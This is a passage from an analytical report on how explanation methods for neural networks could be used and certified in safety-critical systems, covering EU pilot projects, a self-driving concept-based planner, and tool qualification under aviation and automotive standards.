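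### Small samples and old interviews

Fresz and colleagues argue that further interviews with similarly informed people would have changed little, because opinions had already converged on two positions. That may be true within their networks, but this convergence is not evidence of what assessors in other countries or industries think, or people who have never heard of explanation methods and approve products without them. The interviewers also introduced the certification questions by mentioning the EU AI Act's requirement for "sufficient" explainability, which may have steered people towards transparency law and away from the integrity levels and hazard analyses of functional safety.

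The interviews took place before the EU formally adopted the Act in June 2024, and the Siemens white paper is even older. Standards bodies have since published some of the guidance people were asking for, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. AI models have also improved, and the engineers who spoke to Shah and colleagues might find fewer missing components in a diagram today, so their six-week design phase is a poor estimate of how long that phase would take now.

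Complaints about measuring explanations have lasted longer. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) said it was too early to know how complete an explanation would have to be under new regulations and policies, and predicted that safety would require more than transparency rules would. Five years later, nearly half of the people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues still did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and most of them had at least three years' experience in machine learning.

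## Pilot projects and the record of use in service

Interviews show why engineers hesitate to use explanation methods, but not how close the methods are to everyday use. Companies and researchers use "deployment" for anything from a few hours of data collection to a product that thousands of people depend on, so dividing the path to everyday use into four stages makes projects easier to compare.

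| Stage | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline study on company data | Engineers run the method on recorded or simulated data for a real product | Whether the explanations contain useful information |
| 2. Demonstrator on target hardware | The method runs on the kind of computer the product would use | Whether it fits the available time and memory |
| 3. Supervised trial | The system works in real conditions while somebody stands ready to take over | Whether people can use the explanations on the job |
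| 4. Use in an approved product | People depend on the system after an assessor or regulator has accepted it | Whether any benefit lasts |

The Luxembourg tools HUDD, SAFE and SEDE are at the first stage. The Siemens experiment is too, despite its factory setting, because the employees judged pictures of circuit boards rather than boards on the production line.

### The visual landing study and its successor

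*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes two joint projects by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a neural network for visual landing guidance as its example. It examined how to guarantee the network's performance on new images and how to include the network in an aircraft's safety assessment. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a network that detects other aircraft. Only the second project addressed explainability, so the landing study provides evidence about learning assurance but none about explanation methods.

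The first project's main product was a "W-shaped" development process. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. The W adds steps for learning in the middle:

1. The developer collects and labels data that match the requirements.
2. The developer decides which networks to try and how to choose between them, then trains them.
3. The developer measures the chosen network's performance on separate test data.
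4. Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.
5. An independent check confirms that the developer used the data correctly throughout.

The fourth step matters for explanations because the conversion can alter the network. Cima and colleagues require performance guarantees to hold after the network is moved to the aircraft's hardware. Explanations have to remain valid too. A heatmap computed on the developer's workstation describes the original network, and somebody would have to show that it also describes the converted network on the aircraft.

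The second project, the source of EASA's illustrative list of methods, surveyed explanation methods and looked for gaps in learning assurance that these methods could fill. It is closest to the first stage because its main result is an analysis of what explanations could contribute. The document includes a disclaimer that nothing in it should create expectations of future certification.

### SAFEXPLAIN's demonstrators

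SAFEXPLAIN was an EU project to make deep learning certifiable in cars, trains and spacecraft. It ran from October 2022 to September 2025 with six partners. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated the project and contributed expertise in computing platforms. The Swedish research institute RISE supplied AI expertise, and the Basque research centre Ikerlan handled functional safety and the railway case study. NavInfo Europe led the automotive case study, AIKO led the space case study, and exida Development provided an industrial toolset and certification experts.

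The partners designed different architectures, called safety patterns, for different degrees of reliance on the network. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an entry in the EU's research database CORDIS, distinguishes three cases, in which the network supplies extra information related to safety, intervenes in how the system manages safety, or carries out the safety function itself. The project's "Core Demo", described in insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), shows a lower degree of reliance, in which the network influences a decision but does not make it alone. The software consists of replaceable blocks, including separate blocks for running the network, supervising it and diagnosing faults.

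Other components assess whether a prediction deserves trust. According to CORDIS, they look for three problems:

- The input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system trained to identify only people.
- The input resembles the training data, but the network still cannot make a trustworthy prediction from it.
- The input contains too little information, for instance because two objects overlap.

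These checks help indicate whether to trust an output, but they do not explain why the network produced it. They resemble the monitors and confidence values in EASA's objectives more than explanation methods. The project's own description, published by BSC, likewise promises ways to explain "whether predictions can be trusted". A manufacturer could not cite these checks as evidence that heatmaps or counterfactuals are ready for use.

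Explanation is also a smaller part of the published research than the project's name suggests. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists 13 publications, and only the paper introducing the project has "explainable" in its title. Three titles concern uncertainty, three concern redundant networks, two concern adversarial attacks and two concern timing, all sensible topics for a safety project.

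#### What ran, and on what

The space demonstrator is the best documented. In it, a spacecraft approaches a satellite, and a neural network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from greyscale camera images. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the system ran on an NVIDIA Orin AGX, a compact computer common in robotics. At a public event in Barcelona, the team simulated an approach while adding sensor noise, delaying frames and disturbing the network. The diagnostics detected every anomaly, and a separate safety module kept assessing whether docking was feasible.

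That is a good functional test, but AIKO does not report the number of anomalies, the false-alarm rate or the detection delay. A monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would also detect every anomaly. The team chose the disturbances itself, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle faults nobody anticipated. AIKO's conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality" is much stronger than a simulated approach can support.

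The automotive demonstrator drives a virtual car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes a component that uses neural networks to detect lanes and objects, followed by written rules for braking and collision warnings. A supervision component monitors the quality of the detections, and another component overlays the detections, warnings and system status on the video to help with debugging and explainability. An engineer could see from the overlay that the car braked because the software had detected a pedestrian, but if the network had mistaken a traffic cone for a pedestrian, the overlay would not show why.

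Accounts of the railway case describe different functions. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a plan to detect people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the train doors. By July 2025, insideHPC was describing anomaly detection in signalling or onboard diagnostics. These functions have different hazards, so evidence for one would not transfer to the other.

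SAFEXPLAIN therefore reached the second stage. Its space case ran on suitable hardware, but with simulated inputs and no spacecraft at risk.

#### What assessors and standards bodies contributed

BSC describes a plan for two reviews, one by exida's certification experts and one by outside experts under contract. Because exida was also a partner, the outside review would be more convincing. According to CORDIS, "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the project's safety lifecycle positively by March 2024, but CORDIS does not name them or give their criteria. They assessed a development process while the case studies were still unfinished, so their verdict cannot count as approval of a network or an explanation.

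The project also gave standards bodies worked examples of how to include machine learning in a safety-critical system, and its partners learned in return where the standards were heading. These discussions may be one of the project's more lasting contributions, but they do not mean that the standards bodies endorsed its work.

In April 2026, seven months after the project ended, CORDIS's public list of deliverables included interim reports on the platform and the network components, but no final evaluation of the case studies. The partners published reusable material elsewhere. For example, exida Development's *SAFEXPLAIN* (2025) is an open catalogue of scenarios and triggering conditions for all three industries. Another company could use it to test its own system, whether or not that system produces explanations.

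### Dashboards for plant operators

The EXPLAIN project did more to involve the people who would read the explanations. Fifteen partners from Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden worked on eight industrial uses between May 2022 and April 2025, under the European research programme ITEA. Their guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, covers plants such as pulp mills, mines and power stations. The teams studied operators' work, built prototypes, tried them out with users and revised them.

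In one case, ABB and the mining company Boliden designed a dashboard for flotation, which separates valuable minerals from crushed ore. A model forecasts how the process will develop, and the dashboard adds four kinds of information:

| Dashboard element | What it shows | What operators made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | A similar situation from the past | Useful, but confusing when drawn over current data |
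| Sensor plots | Current trends | More useful than the list of models |
| Uncertainty band | How certain the forecast is | Some understood it better than others |
| List of models | Alternative models and their forecasts | Operators liked being able to explore them |

The mixed understanding of the uncertainty band is worrying because a confidence value is often the simplest alternative to an explanation. An operator who misreads the band may act on a forecast with high estimated uncertainty. The dashboard's designers would have to test the band as carefully as any heatmap.

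The teams also found that operators think in terms of cause and effect, while standard importance scores often reflect correlations. In a pulp digester, which cooks wood chips into pulp, an adjustment may take hours to show any effect. An operator wants to know what opening a valve will do. A score for how "important" the valve's position was to the forecast does not predict this, and may lead the operator to make a change that does nothing.

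The EXPLAIN Project recommends evaluating the model and its explanation separately, but observes that operators often do not distinguish between them. An operator may reject a good forecast because its explanation is poor, or trust a bad forecast because its explanation is convincing. The dashboard findings concern comprehension and preference, so they do not show how often either error occurs.

The project's process calls for tests in realistic settings such as customers' sites, which goes further than an offline study. But the published findings describe prototypes, with no record of operators using them to run a live process, so they don't amount to a supervised trial.

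### A self-driving car that displays concepts

The most advanced of the four projects tested an explanation method in a moving car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026) introduces a concept-based method called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, and reports tests by MIT and the self-driving company Motional.

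CW-Net explains the planner, the software that decides which path the car should take. The planner receives a description of the surrounding objects and considers 146 possible paths. For each path, a neural network produces a set of numbers, z, that represents the path and the scene together. A final layer, R, turns z into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car takes the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new parts:

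original planner: score = R(z)

with CW-Net: score = R′(C(z))

C is a classifier that gives each path values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". It uses eight or ten concepts, depending on the version. R′ calculates the score from those values alone. The researchers trained C on labelled driving scenes, trained R′ to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, the two planners' driving results differed by less than 1%.

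#### Faithful numbers, doubtful names

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because the scene can affect the planner's choice of path only through the concept values. This is an advantage over a heatmap computed afterwards.

A concept's name may not describe what its value represents. On held-out data, the classifier's average precision was 23%, so roughly three out of four detections of a concept were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was near zero for the concept "close to cyclist".

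The planner still drove almost as well as before. Eight yes-or-no labels could hardly rank 146 paths, so the graded values probably carry information that their names don't describe. For instance, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" might respond to several situations in which human drivers brake. The display would then show the correct number under a misleading name.

The researchers argue that poorly classified concepts can be especially useful because they reveal what the planner has failed to learn. That is reasonable for an engineer who knows the error rates, but a driver who sees a percentage beside a familiar phrase will probably take the phrase literally.

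#### Three surprises on a test track

A safety driver took the car around a private track with a support engineer and a researcher. The car behaved unexpectedly in three situations, and the display led the driver to a different explanation of each.

| What the car did | Driver's first belief | What the display showed | What the follow-up found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before a passenger pick-up zone | The zone made it stop | "Close to another vehicle" | The car moved off once the driver had taken it farther from the parked cars |
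| Stopped beside a traffic cone | The cone made it stop | "Approaching stopped vehicle", with no vehicle there | The car stopped at the same place after the team removed the cone |
| Stopped for a cyclist | The planner had responded to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" below 1% | The planner received no data on cyclists, and an emergency backup had stopped the car |

The third case matters most for safety. The planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and successful stops had hidden this. After noticing the low reading, the driver began later tests at lower speeds. An engineer could also have found the fault by checking which objects the planner receives as input, but evidently nobody had before the test.

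The other two cases are less conclusive. Removing the cone showed that it was not responsible, but did not prove that the planner had "seen" a stopped vehicle. For the parked cars, the researchers used a simpler version of CW-Net in which the classifier runs alongside the planner without influencing its choice, so the explanation lacked the main design's causal guarantee.

The team followed each explanation with a physical test or further analysis, which is good practice. Most of the evidence came from this follow-up work, with the explanation serving as a hypothesis. An accident investigator could also check explanations this way, but a driver in traffic could not.

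#### From the track to public roads

The researchers also took the car onto public roads in Las Vegas. For safety, the driver steered manually for several hours while CW-Net ran in the background, so no driver on a public road had to base a decision on its explanations. Tomov (2026) adds in Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, that the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". The project thus reached the third stage only on a private track, and its results do not necessarily apply to Motional's current software.

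The researchers used the road recordings in an online experiment with 100 people. One group saw the concepts, and a control group saw information about the car's motion instead, so that both had something extra to read. After a surprising event, people who saw the concepts were better at identifying what the car was responding to (by 1.29 standard deviations), why it acted as it did (1.00) and what it would do in a changed situation (0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 1.01). There was no significant difference between the groups for unsurprising events.

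The third result is the most relevant, because a driver needs to predict a mistake in time to prevent it. The first result may partly reflect people reading the answer off the display. Nobody had to brake or steer, so the experiment did not measure whether drivers take over sooner or avoid more collisions.

The MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* emphasises that engineers could use CW-Net for troubleshooting. The track tests are better evidence for that use than for a display for ordinary drivers. Engineers can replay an event, remove the cone and discard a wrong hypothesis without endangering anyone.

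### What is public about routine use

The published results of these projects support the following placements.

| Project | Stage | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EASA and Daedalean | 1 | An analysis of methods, with aircraft detection as the example |
| SAFEXPLAIN | 2 | Simulated inputs, and monitors more than explanation methods |
| ITEA EXPLAIN | Between 1 and 3 | Prototypes that operators tried out |
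| CW-Net | 3, on a private track | An experimental planner and three incidents |

None of these results is a service record for an approved product, but that does not show that such products are rare. Manufacturers usually keep their safety cases confidential, and a plant has little reason to publish how often its operators ignored an explanation. Engineers may also use heatmaps during development without including them in the product. The EXPLAIN Project notes that Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft all include explanation functions in their general AI platforms, but the wide availability of these tools is poor evidence that they are used in safety work.

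Regulatory approval of a medical device that displays a heatmap over each scan would not show that the heatmap contributes anything. The approval applies to the device for its stated purpose, and may rest mainly on how accurately it finds disease. A hospital would still need evidence that the heatmap is faithful and that doctors make fewer dangerous mistakes with it.

A certificate can be even less direct evidence about an explanation. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800. The certificate covers management processes at a development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. It shows that an assessor can apply the standard in practice, but it does not assess a particular network or any explanation of one.

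In *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems*, Wiggerthale and Reich (2024) systematically reviewed applications in fields such as health, energy and transport, and found that many focus more on transparency and usability than on safety. They propose a framework for making decisions safer, but acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it in real use. Kenny and colleagues report that most research on interpreting driving planners has stayed in simulations or toy setups. Neither paper counts how many methods have reached their intended users, so the share remains uncertain.

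A useful service record needs to include the system's wrong outputs, what people did about them, whether they looked at the explanation, and which version of the network was running. Even a long trial may contain few informative events. In a hypothetical plant with 1,000 outputs a day and one dangerous error per 10,000 outputs, a three-month trial would include about nine such errors. If the staff caught all nine, the operator could be 95% confident only that they catch at least 72% of them (0.05^(1/9)). The trial would also need a comparison group to show that the explanation made the difference.

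### Why pilots stop short of service

The EXPLAIN Project found that explanation methods are hard to scale because they need heavy computing and plants differ, and that companies have to divide the work between local machines and the cloud. Computing limits are tighter in a vehicle. If a network needs 20 milliseconds per image, a method that tests 1,000 masked copies one after another needs 20 seconds. Running the explanation on the same processor as the network may also delay the braking decision. SAFEXPLAIN's partners therefore spent much effort on making the Orin computer's timing predictable. CW-Net avoids most of the extra computation because it calculates its concepts as part of planning, but only a developer who can modify the planner can use it.

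Every update to a network creates more work. Complex models in the EXPLAIN project took hours or days to retrain, which made it difficult to act on operators' feedback. Each new network also needs new explanation tests. For CW-Net, the developer would have to retrain the concept layers too, using the planner's original training data and a concept label for every scene, and the larger of its two datasets had three million scenes. This is a lot of work for a product that is updated often, and Kenny and colleagues suggest learning concepts without labels in future.

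Developers have little assurance that an assessor will give them credit for that cost. The experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed also have not settled who is responsible for a wrong explanation. A pilot can leave both questions open because a safety driver or a simulator limits the consequences of an error, but a manufacturer has to answer them before selling the product.

Some projects try to earn credit by combining explanations with other methods. Fraunhofer IPA's *veoPipe Reliable AI product development process* describes a German project, with TÜV Rheinland among its sponsors, that uses explanations together with formal or data-based verification. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) treats explainability as one requirement for air taxis and spacecraft, alongside traceability, human oversight and a predictable fallback.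 If a product must meet all of these requirements, better explanations alone will not bring it into service.

Failures are also too rare to learn from. The CW-Net team waited for surprising events to occur naturally and based its track results on three. On public roads, it encountered no traffic cones and had to use scenes with pedestrians instead. The SAFEXPLAIN team injected faults, which produces many examples, but only of the kinds the team thought of. For process plants, the EXPLAIN Project cites a lack of large, reliable datasets. Plant operators work hard to prevent the events that would test an explanation, and companies seldom share data on those that occur.

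The EXPLAIN teams had difficulty establishing what operators need from explanations because mature AI was not yet widely deployed in industry. Operators had to imagine how they would use an explanation of a system they had never worked with. Their answers are a reasonable start for a prototype, but their needs may change after a year of daily use.

Research funding rarely lasts long enough to show how explanation methods perform in service. SAFEXPLAIN and EXPLAIN each ran for three years, and SAFEXPLAIN presented its final demonstrators in its last month. Researchers can only begin at that point to collect the evidence that would matter most to a plant or an airline, such as whether staff still read the explanations after a year and what happens after an update. Funders could set aside part of the budget for a follow-up one or two years later, with a commitment from an industrial partner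 to publish failures as well as successes.

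## How certification could accept evidence from explanation tools

A manufacturer has little reason to use an explanation tool beyond a pilot unless an assessor will accept the results as evidence. Aviation and the car industry already have rules on when engineers may rely on software tools such as compilers and code checkers. The evidence these rules require depends on what would happen if the tool made an error that nobody noticed. Assessors can apply the same reasoning to explanation tools.

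### Three roles for an explanation tool

An explanation tool could have any of three roles in a safety-critical project, listed here from the lightest burden of proof to the heaviest.

| Role | What could go wrong | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging aid, whose findings engineers check by other means | Engineers follow a false lead, or stop looking for causes the tool missed | Tests and reviews that do not depend on the tool |
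| Evidence in the safety case | An assessor accepts an unsafe network because an explanation is wrong or incomplete | Tests of faithfulness on the final network, and a measured miss rate on known faults |
| Function shown to operators in service | Somebody follows a dangerous output or overrides a correct one | The same tests, plus assurance of the display software, a user trial and records from service |

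A debugging aid only gives engineers ideas to test. If HUDD groups images of drivers with visible teeth, an engineer can close the mouths in the simulator and run the network again. A false lead wastes an afternoon. A missed cause leaves the team no worse off, provided it still does every test and review it would have done without the tool. A team can easily break this condition without noticing. An engineer who sees no cluster of low-sun images may drop the low-sun tests, which means treating the tool's output as evidence that low sun is harmless. A team can guard against this by writing down in advance what it will conclude if the tool finds nothing.

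Evidence in the safety case has to persuade an assessor, who checks it against the standard but may have no established way to check whether an explanation is correct. The developer therefore has to show that the explanations match what the final network computes and that the explained cases represent the operational design domain. The developer should also submit any explanations that count against the network. EASA notes that development explainability reinforces confidence that a network has no unintended function. An explanation method can do that only if it would reveal an unintended function when one exists.

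This kind of evidence also goes out of date. Under EASA's concept paper, the applicant has to revisit its explanation methods when an approved network is used at another airport, is given a different function or gets a new training framework. If only the aircraft's computer changes, the applicant can reuse its earlier work on the methods. That seems optimistic, because converting a network for new hardware can alter it. A separate objective, IMP-06, partly addresses this by requiring the applicant to verify that the conversion has not harmed the model properties the applicant defined. The applicant could include the faithfulness of the explanations among those properties.

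An explanation shown to operators is part of the product, so the developer has to build the display software to the integrity level that the safety assessment sets. The developer also has to show that the explanation arrives in time, does not delay the network's main output and describes the version of the network that is running. Operators may still follow a wrong output because an accurate explanation beside it reassures them, so the developer needs a user trial that includes dangerous errors by the network.

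### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification shows that a development or verification tool can be trusted for the work it replaces or reduces. In aviation, DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, determines whether a tool needs qualification, and DO-330 describes how to qualify it. The European editions are ED-12C and ED-215. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) accepts them as one way to comply.

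The rules on qualifying tools are less strict than many developers fear, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards. A tool needs no qualification if the developer does not use it to show compliance with an objective, or if somebody independently verifies its output. A compiler normally needs no qualification, even though it produces the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs, because the developer tests the compiled program.

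The exemption is narrower for a tool that cannot introduce errors but could fail to detect them. The independent check then also has to confirm the activity that the tool eliminated, reduced or automated.

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk. The paper is a non-binding contribution to a discussion. EASA also has a separate line of work on trustworthy AI tools, according to Waller's slides.

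"Fully" is a demanding condition for a failure-clustering tool. For the gaze network, HUDD sorted 5,371 failures into 16 clusters. Engineers could test whether each cluster has a real common cause, which would catch false findings but not causes the tool had failed to separate from the others. To find those, they would have to search the images by other means, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The exemption therefore suits a tool used as a debugging aid, but not one used to replace the search.

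### Qualifying a clustering tool in aviation

DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software and could introduce an error. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that could fail to detect an error but not introduce one. Under criterion 3, the developer claims credit only for the check that the tool performs, such as whether source code follows the coding standard. Under criterion 2, the developer also uses the result to eliminate or reduce another process. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and that using a tool under criterion 2 removes one of them.

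The criterion and the criticality of the aircraft software together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The table combines information from Pothon and from Rapita Systems, which publishes guidance on these standards.

| Criterion | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
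| 2: could miss an error, and replaces other checks too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Using a clustering tool instead of searching through failing images would probably fall under criterion 3. If the developer also cancels some rain tests because no rain cluster appeared, criterion 2 would apply. HUDD and SAFE also select images for retraining. This changes the network on board, so it resembles a criterion 1 use. However, the exemption for compilers should cover it if the developer fully verifies the retrained network.

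EASA currently limits networks trained on labelled data to level C, so a clustering tool would need only TQL-5 under criterion 2 or 3. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 14 objectives at TQL-5, compared with 76 at TQL-1. TQL-5 requires no documents on how the tool was built, which the forum calls "a full black box approach", so even a tool from a university laboratory could qualify. At software levels A and B, criterion 2 leads to TQL-4, which requires a description of every function in the tool and more detail about its architecture. According to Pothon, an applicant without these documents can use TQL-5 instead and claim less credit.

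Most of the work at TQL-5 concerns the tool operational requirements, which describe what the user needs the tool to do. The user reviews whether these requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, then runs the tool in the environment where the team will use it. This is fairly simple for a code checker, because the coding standard lists every rule. A hypothetical requirement for a clustering tool might read: "If at least 20 failing images share a cause, the tool shall put most of them in one cluster, and at least 90% of that cluster shall share the cause." Engineers can test this, but nobody can list every possible cause, so a reviewer cannot confirm that the requirement and its tests cover the causes that matter.

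DO-178C was written for conventional software and has no objective for finding out why a neural network fails. An applicant would have to agree with EASA on which learning assurance or explainability objective an explanation tool supports. The planned aviation standard ED-324 may help with this.

### The same tool in a car

Under ISO 26262, a team first judges a tool's impact and its error detection. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one, and TI1 otherwise. Most tools are TI2, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*. Tool error detection is the team's confidence that it would prevent or catch the malfunction. A Siemens blog post defines TD1 as high confidence, TD2 as medium and TD3 as everything else.

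Together, these judgements give the tool confidence level (TCL). A clustering tool is TI2 because it could hide a cause of failure, so its TCL depends on what else the team does. The classifications below are plausible readings of the standard, but an assessor might disagree with them.

| How the team uses the clustering tool | Error detection | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
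| People also search all the failing images | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |
| People search a random sample | TD2 | TCL2 | Needed |
| Nobody else searches | TD3 | TCL3 | Needed |

*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) predicts that the lower rows will be common. It says the errors that machine-learning tools introduce or are supposed to find are hard to detect by other means. A carmaker can still use a tool rated TCL2 or TCL3 after qualifying it, as Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* stresses.

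One way to qualify a tool is to run it on cases with known answers. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes doing this for an existing verification tool, and argues that the test set had to demonstrate the tool's accuracy but did not have to cover every case. A clustering tool could be qualified the same way, although its results would be harder to generalise because the causes of network failures are so varied.

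*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) states that a tool's user is fully responsible for qualifying it, and that the qualification applies only to a specific application. A supplier can help by providing test reports, instructions and lists of known errors, but it cannot sell a clustering tool as qualified for every network.

Carmakers would also be applying ISO 26262 somewhat beyond its scope, since triggering conditions such as low sun fall under ISO 21448. More specific guidance may come from ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI. It includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026).

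### How many planted faults a tool must find

In a qualification test, an independent team could plant faults with known causes in a network and count how many an engineer finds with the tool. For instance, the team could train a copy of the pedestrian network on data in which people with umbrellas are labelled "no pedestrian". An engineer who does not know about the umbrellas would then use the tool on the images the network gets wrong. The fault would count as found only if the engineer named the cause. The team would repeat the test with different faults.

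Suppose the tool misses a fault with probability p, and the faults are independent. The probability that it finds all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the developer needs n to be large enough that a tool with a 5% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of finding everything:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05. Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

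n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.05, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the tool has to find 59 faults without a miss. For p = 0.01, the result is 298.1, so it has to find 299. The required number of faults is approximately 3 ÷ p.

If the developer wants to allow one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Miss rate to be claimed, at 95% confidence | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss allowed |
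|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good tool is more likely to pass the longer test. A tool that misses 1% of faults has about a 55% chance of finding all 59 faults in the shorter test, but a 76% chance of missing at most one of 93 in the longer test. The developer has to choose which test to use before starting. If it plans for 59 faults and adds 34 more after seeing one miss, a tool with a 5% miss rate will pass about 7.5% of the time, so the developer can no longer claim 95% confidence.

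The Luxembourg researchers' experiments show how demanding these numbers are. They planted nine kinds of alteration, such as masks and blur. Each kind counts as one fault, however many images contain it, so finding all nine would only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 28%. People also make mistakes when interpreting clusters. The students who looked at five images per cluster identified the common feature 89% of the time. If engineers did no better, a tool that always formed perfect clusters would have only about one chance in a thousand of passing the 59-fault test.

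The developer also needs a limit on false findings, because a tool that reported every conceivable cause would never miss the real one. The team could include some networks without a planted fault and count how often engineers report one anyway.

The result bounds the miss rate only for faults like those in the test. If the team drew its 59 faults from a list of clothing, weather and camera problems, the 5% claim applies to faults from that list, in the same proportions. It does not cover failures caused by an unusual combination of conditions missing from the list. It also does not establish a 5% miss rate for weather faults alone, which would require testing 59 weather faults.

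The miss rate also doesn't directly measure how often the car will have an accident. If one network has two serious faults and another has 200, a tool that misses 5% will overlook an average of 0.1 faults in the first and 10 in the second. Nobody knows in advance how many faults a network has. The danger from each missed fault depends on how often its condition occurs on the road and how often the resulting error hurts someone. The faults the tool finds also remain dangerous until someone repairs them. To support a claim about failures in use, the developer still needs evidence such as the 30,000 failure-free demands that support a claimed failure probability below one in 10,000.

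### A fragment of a safety case

The usual notation for safety cases, in which evidence supports claims, grew out of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). The model also includes rebuttals, which are circumstances in which the claim would fail. The international definition quoted in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) also requires the developer to state its assumptions explicitly.

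No finite set of tests could support the absolute claim that a pedestrian detector does not depend on the background, so the invented fragment below uses a weaker, measurable claim.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the operational design domain, replacing the background changes whether the network detects the pedestrian in fewer than 1% of scenes (95% confidence) |
| Evidence A: background swaps | The team replaced the background in 299 independently chosen scenes, and no detection changed |
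| Evidence B: heatmaps | In the same scenes, the heatmaps gave the background little weight. The method had passed a weight randomisation test and two deletion tests on the final network |
| Evidence C: clustering | The tool found no failure cluster with a shared background. In its qualification test, engineers using it had identified 59 of 59 planted background faults |
| Assumptions | The scenes and new backgrounds represent the operational design domain, the edited images look natural to the network, and the car runs the version tested |
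| Rebuttal 1 | The network may rely on the shadow at the pedestrian's feet, which the team copied along with the pedestrian |
| Rebuttal 2 | A background with no pedestrian in it may cause ghost braking |
| Response | Repeat the swaps without shadows, and count false detections in empty scenes. The argument remains incomplete until both results are available |

The background swaps are the main support for the claim. They directly test how changing the background affects the output, so they do not depend on the faithfulness of any explanation. The heatmaps alone could not support a figure of 1%, and removing them from the fragment would only slightly weaken the claim.

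The heatmaps may be more useful for finding rebuttals. Bright spots around the pedestrians' feet could lead an engineer to think of the shadow, which the swaps alone would not reveal. The engineer can then test the idea directly, so it no longer matters much whether the heatmap was right.

The clustering result depends on a separate argument that the tool works. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the machine-learning platform and its tools as a separate sub-case, and the 59-fault test would belong there. An assessor could then reject the tool's evidence without rejecting the whole safety argument.

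### Whether certification should require explanations

In *Explainable AI* (January 2026), Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, engineers who study fluid flow and related problems, make one of the most ambitious recent cases for basing certification on explanations. They propose moving certification from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare an explanation to a structural inspection, which shows both why a structure holds up and how it has performed so far.

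Their framework has three parts, which a network that predicts the airflow over a wing can illustrate:

- **Physics-grounded explanation.** Engineers compare the explanations with conservation laws and other known physics. They might check that a prediction of drag depends on the parts of the flow that cause drag.
- **Stress tests.** Engineers watch how the explanations change in extreme or unfamiliar conditions, for instance as the wing approaches a stall.
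- **Uncertainty from explanations.** If the importance scores are inconsistent, engineers treat this as a sign that the network lacks knowledge.

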